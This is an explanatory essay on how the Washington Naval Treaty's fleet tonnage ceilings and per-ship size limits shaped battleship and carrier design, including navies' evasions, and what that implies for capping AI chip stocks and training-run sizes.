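# Limits on Single Warships and on Whole Fleets in the Washington Naval Treaty, and What They Imply for Capping AI Chips and Training Runs

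## What the 1922 treaty limited and how it measured ships

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty, an arms control agreement, on 6 February 1922. It ended a race in battleship building and fixed the relative size of the five battle fleets until the end of 1936. It used two kinds of limit. Fleet ceilings, which historians call quantitative limits, capped the total tonnage a country could hold in a class of ship. Ship limits, which historians call qualitative limits, capped the size and guns of any one ship.

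The 1922 treaty set both ship limits and fleet ceilings for battleships and aircraft carriers, but only ship limits for cruisers. A treaty signed in London in 1930 added fleet ceilings for cruisers and smaller ships, and another signed there in 1936 kept ship limits but dropped fleet ceilings. So within fifteen years the same navies designed ships under both kinds of limit and under ship limits alone. The two can be compared, but only imperfectly, because money, technology and politics also changed over those years.

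### The building race and the bargain

By 1921 the wartime allies were competing to build capital ships, which were battleships and battlecruisers, the biggest gun-armed warships of the time. Sir John Salmond, the judge who signed the treaty for New Zealand, counted fifteen American capital ships under construction and fourteen Japanese ones under way or ready to start in his report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922). Britain was preparing four more, each of nearly 50,000 tons and costing about £10 million. None of the governments could easily afford this. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history written for the US Navy, puts financial worries first among the reasons the five countries negotiated. Salmond also thought the treaty's main significance was financial.

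According to a history from Kansas State University, the US Navy's advisory General Board wanted the three largest navies to keep completing capital ships until the American and British battle fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese 600,000. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, instead proposed an immediate halt when he opened the conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. "One program inevitably leads to another," he told the delegates in a speech printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), and he saw no point in rules about how the competition should continue. He offered to scrap fifteen new American capital ships, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million, and fifteen older ones, if Britain and Japan made comparable cuts. Nobody would begin a new capital ship for ten years. After that, according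 to The Spectator (1921), each country could replace its old ships up to a total of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, with no single ship above 35,000 tons.

Hughes's plan therefore included limits on both single ships and whole fleets from the first day, and he meant the fleet ceilings to cover much more than battleships. For cruisers and destroyers combined, he proposed 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. For submarines, he proposed 90,000 tons for each of the two larger navies and 54,000 for Japan, and for carriers, 80,000 and 48,000. He left out aircraft because, he said, a navy could readily adapt them from commercial types. Of these three ceilings, only the one on carriers survived the negotiations, and the conference raised it.

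The ratio caused the most trouble. Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, but Hughes was offering 60. Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, Japan's chief delegate, accepted the lower figure in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific islands. An essay from the U.S. Naval Institute calls this the essential bargain of the conference, because an American fleet crossing the ocean without a forward base to supply it would arrive weaker, which made up for some of Japan's missing tonnage. The freeze became Article XIX, which did not cover Hawaii and covered British possessions only east of the 110th meridian, so Britain could still fortify Singapore.

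Japan also held on to the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just entered service and that schoolchildren had helped to pay for. As Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, tells it, the price was that the United States finished two nearly complete battleships and Britain built two new ones. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), compares what Hughes asked for with what the three countries gave up:

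| Country | Hughes's proposal (tons scrapped or abandoned) | Treaty (tons scrapped or abandoned) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| Great Britain | 583,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 |

The concessions over single ships changed these totals only a little. Salmond also points out that the delegates based the ratio roughly on the navies that existed in 1921. They could instead have shared out tonnage by how much sea each country had to defend, which would have favoured Britain, or by what each could afford, which would have favoured the United States.

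### Tons, guns and classes of ship

A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so naval architects give a ship's weight as its displacement. The treaty's ton is the long ton of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. Displacement is a fair guide to fighting power because guns, armour and engines all add weight, so a designer who wants thicker armour at a fixed displacement has to save weight elsewhere. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of the gun's calibre, which is the width of its bore, so a 16-inch shell weighs about eight times as much as an 8-inch one.

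Battleships had the heaviest guns and the thickest armour. Battlecruisers had similar guns but usually gave up armour for speed. Cruisers were smaller, fairly fast, long-range ships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Destroyers were smaller still, mostly between 1,000 and 1,500 tons at the time, and carried torpedoes. Aircraft carriers were so new that the treaty classed every existing one as experimental.

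The treaty classifies ships mostly by tonnage and gun size, whereas these descriptions go by purpose. Its text, which the US State Department printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines a new capital ship as any warship other than a carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or has a gun above 8 inches. A 6,000-ton ship with a single 9-inch gun would therefore have counted as a capital ship. The definition of a carrier does include a purpose, since it covers warships above 10,000 tons designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". The treaty does not define cruisers, destroyers or submarines, which are left as warships that fit neither definition.

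A ship's tonnage depends on what is counted as aboard. A ship can weigh thousands of tons more when it leaves port with full tanks than when it returns. The treaty therefore defined a new measure, standard displacement, as the weight of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", including ammunition, stores, food and drinking water, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Reserve feed water is the spare fresh water for the boilers.

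According to Naval Gazing, the Americans pressed to leave fuel out of a ship's measured tonnage. Their ships had to cross the Pacific, while an Italian ship might never leave the Mediterranean. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each build a cruiser to a limit of 10,000 tons, and one needs 3,000 tons of oil while the other needs 1,000. If fuel counts toward the limit, the long-range ship has 7,000 tons left for hull, guns, armour and engines, and the short-range ship has 9,000. If fuel doesn't count, both have 10,000. The long-range ship is still at a disadvantage, though a much smaller one, because the bigger hull around its tanks does count.

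The drawback was that nobody could observe standard displacement, because no ship ever went to sea fully stocked with shells and food but with empty fuel tanks. The navy that owned the ship had to calculate it. The measure also applied only to ships completed after the treaty, and existing ships kept the rating their own country's system had given them. For surface ships, the definition stayed the same through 1936. The 1930 treaty, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, took over the 1922 rules for surface ships and added a separate measure for submarines, and the text of the 1936 treaty at the National Library of New Zealand has the same definition for surface ships.

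### The two limits, class by class

Article IV caps the total tonnage of each country's capital ships at 525,000 tons for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. Articles V and VI limit each capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The fleet ceilings are exact multiples of the ship limit, equal to fifteen, nine and five ships of 35,000 tons. Salmond expected the American and British fleets to settle at fifteen ships each, and the Japanese at nine, by 1942. He noted that France and Italy could choose a few large ships or a larger number of small ones. A fleet ceiling leaves that choice to each country, within the maximum size set by the ship limit.

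The ceilings in Article IV are for replacement tonnage, so they did not fully bind at first. The British Empire began with twenty-two named ships and 580,450 tons, well over its eventual ceiling. One of them, HMS *Hood*, was far above the ship limit at 41,200 tons, but the treaty lists her by name among the ships Britain could keep. In the meantime, schedules held the fleets down by fixing which old ships each country would scrap and when it could start new ones. Apart from the ships that the treaty itself allowed, no country could begin a capital ship until November 1931, and after that it could generally replace a ship only once the old one was twenty years old. Any credit for what happened to battleship building therefore has to be divided among this timetable, the ship limit and the fleet ceilings.

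The treaty also restricted changes to existing ships, because a navy forbidden to build a bigger battleship might enlarge one it already had. It allowed additions only for defence against air or submarine attack, up to 3,000 tons per ship, and banned most changes to side armour and main guns. The rules were looser for France and Italy.

Carriers also had both fleet and ship limits. Article VII capped total carrier tonnage at 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. Article IX limited each carrier to 27,000 tons, but let a country have two of up to 33,000 tons if they fitted under its fleet ceiling. The country could convert these two from capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap. No carrier could have a gun above 8 inches. A carrier with any gun above 6 inches could have at most ten guns, or eight if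 the ship was above 27,000 tons, not counting anti-aircraft guns and guns of 5 inches or less. The gun rules were meant to stop navies from counting a battleship with a flight deck as a carrier.

Under Articles XI and XII, no other warship could exceed 10,000 tons, and no new one could have a gun above 8 inches. The treaty used the same two figures as the lower bounds for a capital ship, so no ship could fall between the classes. But it set no fleet ceiling for these smaller ships. Britain would not accept the totals proposed for cruisers, and the conference gave up on limiting their number or combined tonnage.

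Article XI's limit of 10,000 tons per ship had no practical effect on destroyers and submarines, since a vessel of 1,500 tons was far below it. Salmond told his government that the treaty did not restrict these vessels at all, which is technically wrong because Article XI did cover them.

The table shows which limits applied to each class under the three treaties.

| Class of ship | 1922 fleet ceiling | 1922 ship limit | 1930 fleet ceiling | 1930 ship limit | 1936 fleet ceiling | 1936 ship limit |
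|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aircraft carriers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cruisers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Destroyers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Submarines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table's 1930 ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines bound only the United States, the British Empire and Japan. Japan and Italy had not signed the 1936 treaty when Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, presented it for ratification in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936). He called their absence, and the lack of any reduction in total tonnage, "regrettable but unavoidable omissions".

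The table also shows that every class had a ship limit under every treaty, even if only a nominal one. Cruisers show what happens without a fleet ceiling, but no class in these years had a fleet ceiling and no ship limit, so we have to infer from the other cases how that arrangement would have worked.

### Notification, scrapping and the way out

The treaty's other rules made the limits harder to evade. Each country had to tell the others promptly which capital ships and carriers it planned to replace, and when it authorised the replacements, laid their keels (the start of construction) and completed them. It also had to report each new ship's standard displacement, length, beam and mean draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). A naval architect can estimate a ship's weight from its length, beam and draught, so the other countries could roughly check the declared tonnage, although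 the dimensions were also self-reported.

This duty did not cover cruisers. Under Article XVI, a country that built a cruiser for a foreign customer outside the treaty had to report the contract, the keel-laying and the dimensions to the other parties, but it did not have to report an identical cruiser built for its own navy.

Hughes's draft forbade anyone to make parts of hulls, engines or guns before the government authorised the ship they were for. The signed treaty omits this rule, which would have made it harder to stockpile components and then build quickly.

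The treaty let a country scrap a condemned ship by sinking it, breaking it up or converting it into a target, though it could keep only one target ship at a time. For the first round of scrapping, it had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make each ship useless for war by removing or destroying the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio, and either the side armour and conning tower or the engines. It had to finish scrapping the ships within eighteen months of entry into force. These steps left visible results, such as missing turrets, that were hard to disguise.

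Several articles restricted ways of evading the treaty through other countries or other kinds of ship. Article XV held warships built for outside countries to the same limits as the parties' own, except that the allowance for 33,000-ton carriers did not extend to exports. Other articles barred a party at war from seizing a warship it was building for another country, and barred parties from selling or giving warships to foreign navies. In peacetime, parties could strengthen the decks of merchant ships for guns of up to 6 inches, but could not otherwise prepare them for conversion into warships.

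The drafters expected the limits to become outdated. Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty's first eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments", which meant 1931 at the earliest, since the treaty took effect in August 1923. Any party could also call for a conference sooner if it thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936, and after that unless a party gave two years' notice to end it. Notice from one country ended the treaty for all five, and Japan gave notice in December 1934.

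The treaty gave no party the right to inspect another's ships, dockyards or plans. It also set no penalties for breaches and established no body to rule on them. Each government declared its own figures, and the others had to accept them or check them as best they could by other means.

### The same choice for AI

For artificial intelligence, states could likewise agree to limit a total, the size of a single unit, or both. A chip-stock cap would limit the total computing capacity of the AI chips a country holds. Chips differ in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A per-run cap would limit the size of any one training run, the computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using a large body of data until the model works. Developers measure that size in FLOP, or floating-point operations,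 each a single step of arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication.

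## Battleships under both a fleet ceiling and a ship limit

Under the fleet ceilings for capital ships, the United States and Britain could each have 15 ships of the maximum 35,000 tons, Japan could have 9, and France and Italy could each have 5. With ships of 25,000 tons, roughly the size of Britain's older battleships, the United States and Britain could each have 21 and Japan 12. But no country could use its tonnage for fewer ships of more than 35,000 tons each.

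If the treaty had contained only the fleet ceilings, Britain could have built ten ships to a 48,000-ton design it had in 1921 and still been 45,000 tons under its ceiling of 525,000. A ship that large could be faster, better armoured and more heavily armed than any ship of 35,000 tons, so the other navies would have had a reason to replace their own fleets with bigger ships. Every navy would have paid for a new generation of battleships, even though total tonnage stayed level.

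With only the ship limit, a 35,000-ton battleship would have become obsolete more slowly, because no rival ship could outclass it just by being larger. But a rich country could still have built thirty of them. The 5:5:3 ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets would have disappeared, since the treaty expressed it only through the fleet ceilings.

### How large ships were becoming in 1921

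The American battleship *Delaware*, completed in 1910, displaced 20,000 tons. The *Maryland*, completed in 1921, displaced 32,600, and the South Dakota class then under construction would have displaced 43,200. So American battleships were on course to double in size in little more than a decade. British and Japanese designers were planning ships just as big.

| Design | Country | Ships planned | Displacement (long tons) | Main guns | Speed (knots) |
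|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G3 | Britain | 4 | 48,000 | Nine 16-inch | 32 |
| South Dakota | United States | 6 | 43,200 | Twelve 16-inch | 23 |
| Lexington | United States | 6 | 43,500 | Eight 16-inch | 33 |
| Kii | Japan | 4 | 41,900 | Ten 16-inch | 30 |
| Number 13 | Japan | 4 | 46,700 | Eight 18-inch | 30 |

Most of these weights include some fuel, so they are a little above standard displacement. Guns were growing too. Britain also planned to order four battleships with 18-inch guns in 1922 if the Washington talks failed, and an 18-inch shell weighs about 40 percent more than a 16-inch one. According to Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson*, British designers considered ships even larger than the G3 but gave them up because they would not have fitted into the docks for maintenance. Docks therefore already set a rough limit on ship size, although a government could raise it by paying for bigger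 docks.

The treaty's limit of 35,000 tons per ship was slightly above the tonnage of the newest American and Japanese ships afloat and well below that of every design in the table. It let those two navies keep their best finished ships while ruling out the next generation.

The treaty did more to stop some of these designs than others. The American ships were already under construction, and the United States later finished two of the Lexingtons as aircraft carriers. The Kii and Number 13 classes were still plans. Britain ordered its four G3s in October 1921, suspended them a month later and cancelled them in February 1922. Naval Gazing calls the orders essentially a backup in case the talks failed. According to the history website Navy General Board (not the US Navy board of that name), the government placed the orders purely as leverage in the talks, and the Treasury never intended to pay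 for the ships. If that is right, Britain gave up very little by cancelling them.

### The fleets of 1922 and the exception for Hood

The fleets that countries kept in 1922 did not yet match the ceilings. Britain's fleet fell from 580,450 tons to 558,950 once it had built the two new ships the treaty allowed and scrapped four old ones, but it was still 33,950 tons above its ceiling. The table shows each fleet's tonnage after these first replacements, based on the lists in Foreign Relations of the United States, with the French and Italian figures converted from metric tons.

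| Country | Ships kept | Tonnage kept | Fleet ceiling | Full-size ships under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,850 | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 20 | 558,950 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 10 | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 10 | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 5 |

Every country kept more ships than its fleet ceiling would have allowed at 35,000 tons each, because the old ships were smaller. The numbers would fall as 35,000-ton ships replaced them.

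HMS *Hood* was a different kind of exception because Britain already had her, and the treaty only forbade countries to build or acquire ships over the limit, which she exceeded by 6,200 tons. Hughes's opening plan had let each of the three largest navies keep one very recent ship, and *Hood* was Britain's. Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, argued that she was less modern than she looked, because her designers had begun work before the Battle of Jutland in 1916 and could only partly adapt her to its lessons. The Americans accepted his argument.

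The exception gave Britain an advantage in size for as long as the treaty lasted. Other countries could not build a ship to match *Hood*, so it remained the largest warship in the world. Britain could not repeat the advantage, because any replacement for *Hood* would have been limited to 35,000 tons.

### Nelson and Rodney

Britain's two new ships came out of the dispute over the *Mutsu*. If Japan kept her and the United States finished two more ships with 16-inch guns, Britain would have no ships to match them. So in December 1921 Balfour asked for two G3s and offered to scrap extra old ships. Hughes refused. According to Navy General Board, he thought ships of that size would upset the calculation that gave Britain and the United States equal total tonnage and roughly equal fighting power. In other words, he needed the ship limit so that equal fleet ceilings would still mean roughly equal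 fighting power. Balfour settled for two ships of 35,000 tons each, and Britain agreed to scrap four old battleships totalling 91,500 tons.

These became HMS *Nelson* and HMS *Rodney*, both begun in December 1922 and completed in 1927. Naval Gazing points out that their designers were the first to work under a hard limit on displacement and had to get as close to it as possible to maximise the ships' power. The designers kept the G3's nine 16-inch guns and much of its armour, including a 14-inch belt alongside the ammunition magazines. They mainly gave up speed, which fell from 32 knots to 23.

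They also looked for ways to save weight elsewhere. They placed all three gun turrets close together in front of the bridge, which shortened the part of the ship that needed the thickest armour. They made the hull a full deck taller, because a taller hull resists bending better and so can have a lighter structure. They used stronger steel, aluminium fittings, and decks of Douglas fir instead of teak. Some of these savings depended on British standards. When American designers tried the same layout, they found that it saved no weight, because the US Navy required side armour along 60 percent of the waterline.

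Saving weight caused problems. The new triple gun mountings were unreliable for years and usually fired only about one round per gun per minute. Firing the guns towards the stern damaged the ship, and the light structure probably made this worse. The guns were also inaccurate, but this was because the navy had chosen a light, fast shell on the basis of inadequate trials, not because of the weight saving.

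Britain calculated that *Nelson* displaced 33,300 tons and *Rodney* 33,730, both comfortably under the limit. But the ships had compartments designed to hold water as protection against torpedoes, and Britain left that water out of its calculation. Naval Gazing puts the water at 2,870 tons, which would have brought the ships to 36,170 and 36,600 tons, both over the limit. Britain argued that the water was not part of the ship's standard load. This argument looks weak, because the treaty's definition excluded only fuel and reserve feed water. Britain also tried to hide the practice from the other navies, but most of them noticed.

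The ship limit did save money. Each ship built under it cost about £7.5 million, against the £10 million or so that Salmond gave for a ship of nearly 50,000 tons. The gap in fighting power was probably smaller than one would expect from the raw tonnages. Naval Gazing estimates that *Nelson* was about 10,000 tons lighter than a G3, after adjusting for the different ways of measuring them.

### Rebuilding old ships

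While navies could not build new battleships, they improved the ones they had. The treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for thicker deck armour, which protected against bombs, and for bulges, which are extra compartments along the outside of the hull that make a torpedo explode further from the ship's vital parts. For a 27,500-ton ship such as the American *Nevada*, this was an increase of 11 percent.

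The treaty banned most other changes to armour and main guns, with a few exceptions. France and Italy could thicken their ships' armour within the same 3,000 tons and fit larger guns, up to 16 inches. Britain could finish work it had already begun on the armour of the battlecruiser *Renown*.

Thicker decks helped protect battleships from each other's shells as well as from aircraft bombs, because a shell fired from very long range falls steeply and tends to hit the deck. Naval Gazing suggests that the delegates did not realise this.

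The longest argument was about gun elevation. A gun shoots further when its barrel points higher, up to a point, but the turrets on many older American battleships allowed only 15 degrees. Hansard (1923), the record of debates in the British Parliament, gives these maximum ranges:

| Guns | Elevation (degrees) | Range (yards) |
|---|---|---|
| American 14-inch | 15 | 21,000 |
| American 16-inch | 30 | 34,500 |
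| British 15-inch | 20 | 24,300 |
| British 15-inch | 30 | 30,300 |

A British ship with the higher gun elevation could therefore outrange most American battleships by more than 9,000 yards. This advantage mattered more as aircraft began to observe where shells landed, which let ships aim at targets over the horizon.

Congress voted $6.5 million to increase the elevation of the guns on thirteen battleships, partly on mistaken information. Hughes had said publicly that Britain had done the same to its own guns, but he withdrew the claim after Britain told him it had altered none (his retraction is preserved in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). Edwin Denby, the Secretary of the Navy, conceded in the *Statement Issued to the Press by the Navy Department* that his department had exaggerated the gap in range, and he held the money back until Congress gave further instructions. The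 British government told Parliament in May 1923 that the Americans had dropped the idea in return for an assurance that Britain would not raise its guns either.

The truce left open whether the treaty allowed higher gun elevation. The treaty banned changes to the "calibre, number or general type of mounting" of the main guns but did not mention elevation. Britain considered higher elevation a breach, and a minister confirmed in Hansard (1924) that it had told the United States so and was telling Japan. Japan considered it a minor alteration. Papers Past's *The American Navy* reports that in January 1925 Hughes told Congress he agreed with Japan but warned that the change might revive naval competition.

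American admirals still wanted the work done. Robert Coontz, who commanded the US fleet, complained in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Great Britain* (1924) that thirteen of his older capital ships needed new engines, higher gun elevation and anti-aircraft guns to be of much use in war. Curtis Wilbur, Denby's successor, would not recommend the spending because the administration was trying to economise. The United States eventually increased the gun elevation of the *Nevada* and her sister ship, over British objections. Nobody could rule on the question, so each country followed its own reading of the treaty.

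Japan clearly broke the treaty when it rebuilt the *Nagato* and the *Mutsu* between 1934 and 1936. The treaty lists each ship at 33,800 tons. After the work, *Nagato* had a standard displacement of 39,130 tons and *Mutsu* 39,050. Each ship had gained more than 5,000 tons, when the treaty allowed 3,000, and both now exceeded the 35,000-ton limit for new construction. The true increase was probably larger, because the 33,800-ton figure was Japan's own rating and included some fuel. Japan had given notice to end the treaty, but the limits still bound it until the end of 1936.

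### How well the limits held, and why

Apart from *Nelson* and *Rodney*, the three largest navies began no capital ships between the signing of the treaty and the end of 1936. By that measure the treaty worked very well, but the fleet ceilings and the ship limit were only part of the reason.

The ten-year building holiday was the main constraint on battleships after 1922. The 1930 London treaty extended it by five years and had the three navies scrap more old ships. According to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, this left the United States and Britain with equal numbers of capital ships and two-thirds more than Japan, which matches totals of 15, 15 and 9. The navies therefore reached the numbers Salmond had expected for 1942 about a decade early, by scrapping ships rather than replacing them. The fifteen remaining American ships totaled about 456,000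 tons at their 1922 ratings. That put the United States nearly 70,000 tons under its ceiling, enough for one more full-size ship and most of another, but the holiday prevented it from building them.

France and Italy had more freedom, since the treaty let them begin new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931, but neither did in those years. France then began the *Dunkerque* in 1932 at 26,500 tons, well inside the ship limit, whereas Italy's *Littorio*, begun in 1934, was more than 6,000 tons over it when finished. Two ships are little evidence of how countries behave when they can build under both limits.

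Governments were also reluctant to spend. At a naval conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain proposed cutting the ship limit to 30,000 tons and raising the working life of a capital ship from 20 years to 26, which The Spectator's *Naval Limitation* welcomed because it would put off replacements for six years. Britain repeated the offer in 1928, in a letter that the U.S. State Department received from its delegation. Since Britain wanted lower limits and later replacements, it was not pressing to exceed the limits it had. When *Nelson* was launched in 1925, a newspaper article, Papers Past's *New British Battle-ship*, even suggested that she and *Rodney* would probably be the last battleships anyone built.

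Cost is a weaker explanation for 1922. The United States had already spent heavily on the new ships it gave up, and Japan was building too. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1926 article *He that commands the sea .... commands the world itself* claimed that battleships capable of 35 knots would already have been at sea without the limit on displacement. That is one writer's opinion, but the Lexingtons' design speed of 33 knots makes it plausible. Most likely, the treaty stopped a generation of ships, at least part of which the United States and Japan would have completed, and the building holiday and tight budgets then kept anyone from starting another. The ship limit mattered most for the two British ships and for the replacements navies were planning. The fleet ceilings set how far each fleet would eventually shrink, but no large navy got as far as rebuilding its fleet up to its ceiling.

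According to *Naval Gazing*, the long gap in orders during the building holiday did terrible damage to Britain's private battleship builders. The Armstrong yard, whose owners had built *Nelson*, closed, as did Beardmore's. Admiral David Beatty, one of Britain's delegates, had wanted the navies to keep building at a reduced pace, but he lost the argument. Slower building would have kept the shipyards in work and might have prevented this damage.

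## Aircraft carriers and the choice of ship size under a fleet ceiling

The ten-year building holiday covered battleships but not carriers, and in 1922 the American and Japanese navies had hardly any carriers. Both navies could start building at once, so they had to decide how to divide a fixed total tonnage among new ships. Britain faced no such decision over *Nelson* and *Rodney*, because making them smaller would not have allowed it to build a third battleship.

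The treaty limited total carrier tonnage to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, exactly enough for five and three carriers, respectively, of the maximum 27,000 tons. A country could also choose more, smaller carriers, or use the exception that allowed it two of up to 33,000 tons.

### Lexington and Saratoga, Akagi and Kaga

The US Navy had considered carriers much larger than 27,000 tons. Its designers drew five carriers in 1920 and 1921, and four of the designs in the Naval Historical Center's *Aircraft Carrier Preliminary Design Drawings* are between 34,500 and 39,000 tons. The navy also had six unfinished Lexington-class battlecruisers, and it used the exception to turn two of them into carriers.

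The treaty's stated reason for allowing conversions was economy. The navy estimated that converting each hull would cost $22.4 million, on top of the $6.7 million already spent on it, against $27.1 million for a new carrier. But *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact* (Alvey, 2023) reports that the two ships cost over $40 million each, more than twice what Congress had first authorised.

They were also too heavy. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2*, a plan dated twelve days after the treaty was signed, gives a displacement of 33,000 tons under the treaty's definition, but the finished ships displaced about 36,000. The navy could have saved the weight by halving the engine power, but this would have made the ships about 7 knots slower. Instead, it claimed that the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack also covered the conversions.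 According to Naval Gazing, the navy listed the ships at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk" for almost their entire careers.

This stretched the wording of the clause, which is about rebuilding "retained" ships and adding protection to "existing tonnage". Those terms suggest ships already in service, but *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were unfinished. The other countries did not object.

The American reading loosened the fleet ceiling as well as the ship limit. Counting the two ships at 33,000 tons each left the United States 69,000 tons for other carriers. Counting them at 36,000 each would have left 63,000, less than the 68,800 tons of carriers that the navy later built under the remaining allowance.

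Japan planned to convert two battlecruisers, *Akagi* and *Amagi*, into carriers. The earthquake of September 1923 wrecked *Amagi*, so Japan converted the unfinished battleship *Kaga* instead. It declared both carriers at 26,900 tons, just under the ordinary limit of 27,000. That left 27,200 tons under its fleet ceiling, enough for one more full-size carrier.

Somogyi and Blanton report that Japan rebuilt both ships between 1934 and 1938 to carry more aircraft. When *Kaga*'s rebuild was finished in 1935, the ship displaced about 38,200 tons, more than 5,000 tons over the treaty's highest limit for any carrier. The treaty was still in force, so this was a clear breach.

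### Dividing the remaining 69,000 tons

The United States could have used its 69,000 tons in several ways:

| Size of each ship (tons) | Number of ships | Tons left over |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 2 | 15,000 |
| 23,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 3 | 9,000 |
| 13,800 | 5 | 0 |

In 1927, the navy's General Board recommended building one 13,800-ton carrier a year for five years, according to MacDonald's *Carriers from the Keel*, a 1962 history in the magazine *Naval Aviation News*. Each ship would take up exactly a fifth of the remaining tonnage.

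Some officers also favored small carriers. Rear Admiral William Moffett argued from British and Japanese experience that small carriers could keep more aircraft in operation than large ones of the same total tonnage. Bruce Leighton, an aide to the Secretary of the Navy, suggested using them to protect the battle fleet, hunt submarines, scout and attack shore bases. A navy with more carriers could do more of these jobs in different places at once. But the Board made its recommendation before *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had entered service, so it had no experience with large carriers to draw on.

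Congress authorised only one of the five ships, in February 1929. The following year, the lowest bid to build it exceeded the available funds by about $2.16 million. The navy gave up the catapults, reduced the space for ammunition and replaced the torpedo planes with bombers. The ship, *Ranger*, entered service in 1934 at 14,500 tons, 700 more than planned.

*Ranger* could operate 75 aircraft, almost as many as the 78 that *Lexington*'s designers had planned for, on less than half the tonnage. Moffett was right by that measure, but *Ranger* was slower and had less protection. A navy memorandum from May 1931 suggested that the next carriers should reach 32.5 knots, about 3 knots more than the plan for *Ranger*, and have better protection against torpedoes and an armoured deck over the engines, magazines and aircraft fuel.

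Before *Ranger* was launched, the General Board had decided that a carrier needed at least 20,000 tons to be effective. In September 1932 it asked for two ships of that size, which became *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. Historians usually go further and describe *Ranger* as too small to fight in the Pacific. Alvey disputes this. He traces several of their accounts to a single letter from 1931, and cites an order from Admiral Chester Nimitz in March 1945 that *Ranger* be ready for emergency combat. The navy may therefore have wanted larger carriers without thinking *Ranger* was useless.

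The last carrier had to fit into whatever remained. The General Board asked for a 15,200-ton ship to replace *Langley*, an old experimental carrier that the navy did not count against the ceiling. MacDonald treats this request separately from *Wasp*, the carrier that the navy ordered in 1934. But 15,200 tons is exactly what the ceiling would have left after a *Ranger* of 13,800 tons and two ships of 20,000, so the Board was probably asking for the same tonnage that went to *Wasp*. By MacDonald's figures for the finished ships, the navy used almost the whole allowance:

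| Ship | Entered service | Tons counted | Tons left under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 1927 | 66,000 | 69,000 |
| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 | 54,500 |
| *Yorktown* | 1937 | 19,800 | 34,700 |
| *Enterprise* | 1938 | 19,800 | 14,900 |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 | 200 |

*Wasp* was well below the size the Board now considered the minimum, and Alvey notes that she was no faster or better protected than *Ranger*. The navy built her that size because the ceiling left no room for a bigger ship. Her size stayed the same even though the ceiling expired before her launch.

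The ship limit would have let the navy build *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* at 27,000 tons each. That would have taken another 14,400 tons and left only 500, so the navy could not have built *Wasp*. The main effect of adding a fleet ceiling to a ship limit is that, when a country expects to use its whole allowance, every ton it adds to one ship comes out of another. Under a ship limit alone, a larger ship costs more money but doesn't reduce what else the navy may build, so a navy that can afford it has little reason to stay below the maximum.

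The ceiling could influence designs long before the fleet reached it. In 1927, the United States was still 69,000 tons below the ceiling, but the General Board was already planning how to use that tonnage. Cost also favored the 13,800-ton design, because *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had been so expensive, and Congress then paid for only one ship. A navy on a tight budget might have chosen small carriers even without a ceiling. *Wasp* is the clearest evidence that tonnage itself was a constraint, because by then the Board had asked for larger ships and obtained them.

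The carriers navies built after the ceilings lapsed at the end of 1936 fit this explanation but don't prove it. Japan began two carriers of about 25,000 tons, *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku*. The United States repeated the *Yorktown* design for *Hornet*, which Congress authorised in 1938, and also worked on the larger Essex class. Both navies had other reasons to want bigger ships, because aircraft were getting heavier and war was getting closer.

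### A carrier too small to count

The drafters had given carriers their own class because, as Naval Gazing explains, it was already obvious that they would outgrow the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers. But their definition covered only carriers above 10,000 tons, so smaller ones came under the same rules as cruisers, with no fleet ceiling to limit how many a country could build.

The Americans looked into ships of this size. A January 1925 drawing at the Naval Historical Center shows a carrier of exactly 10,000 tons with four 6-inch guns and a speed of 30 knots, but the navy did not build it. In the same year, the General Board briefly considered converting 10,000-ton cruisers into carriers, but rejected the idea.

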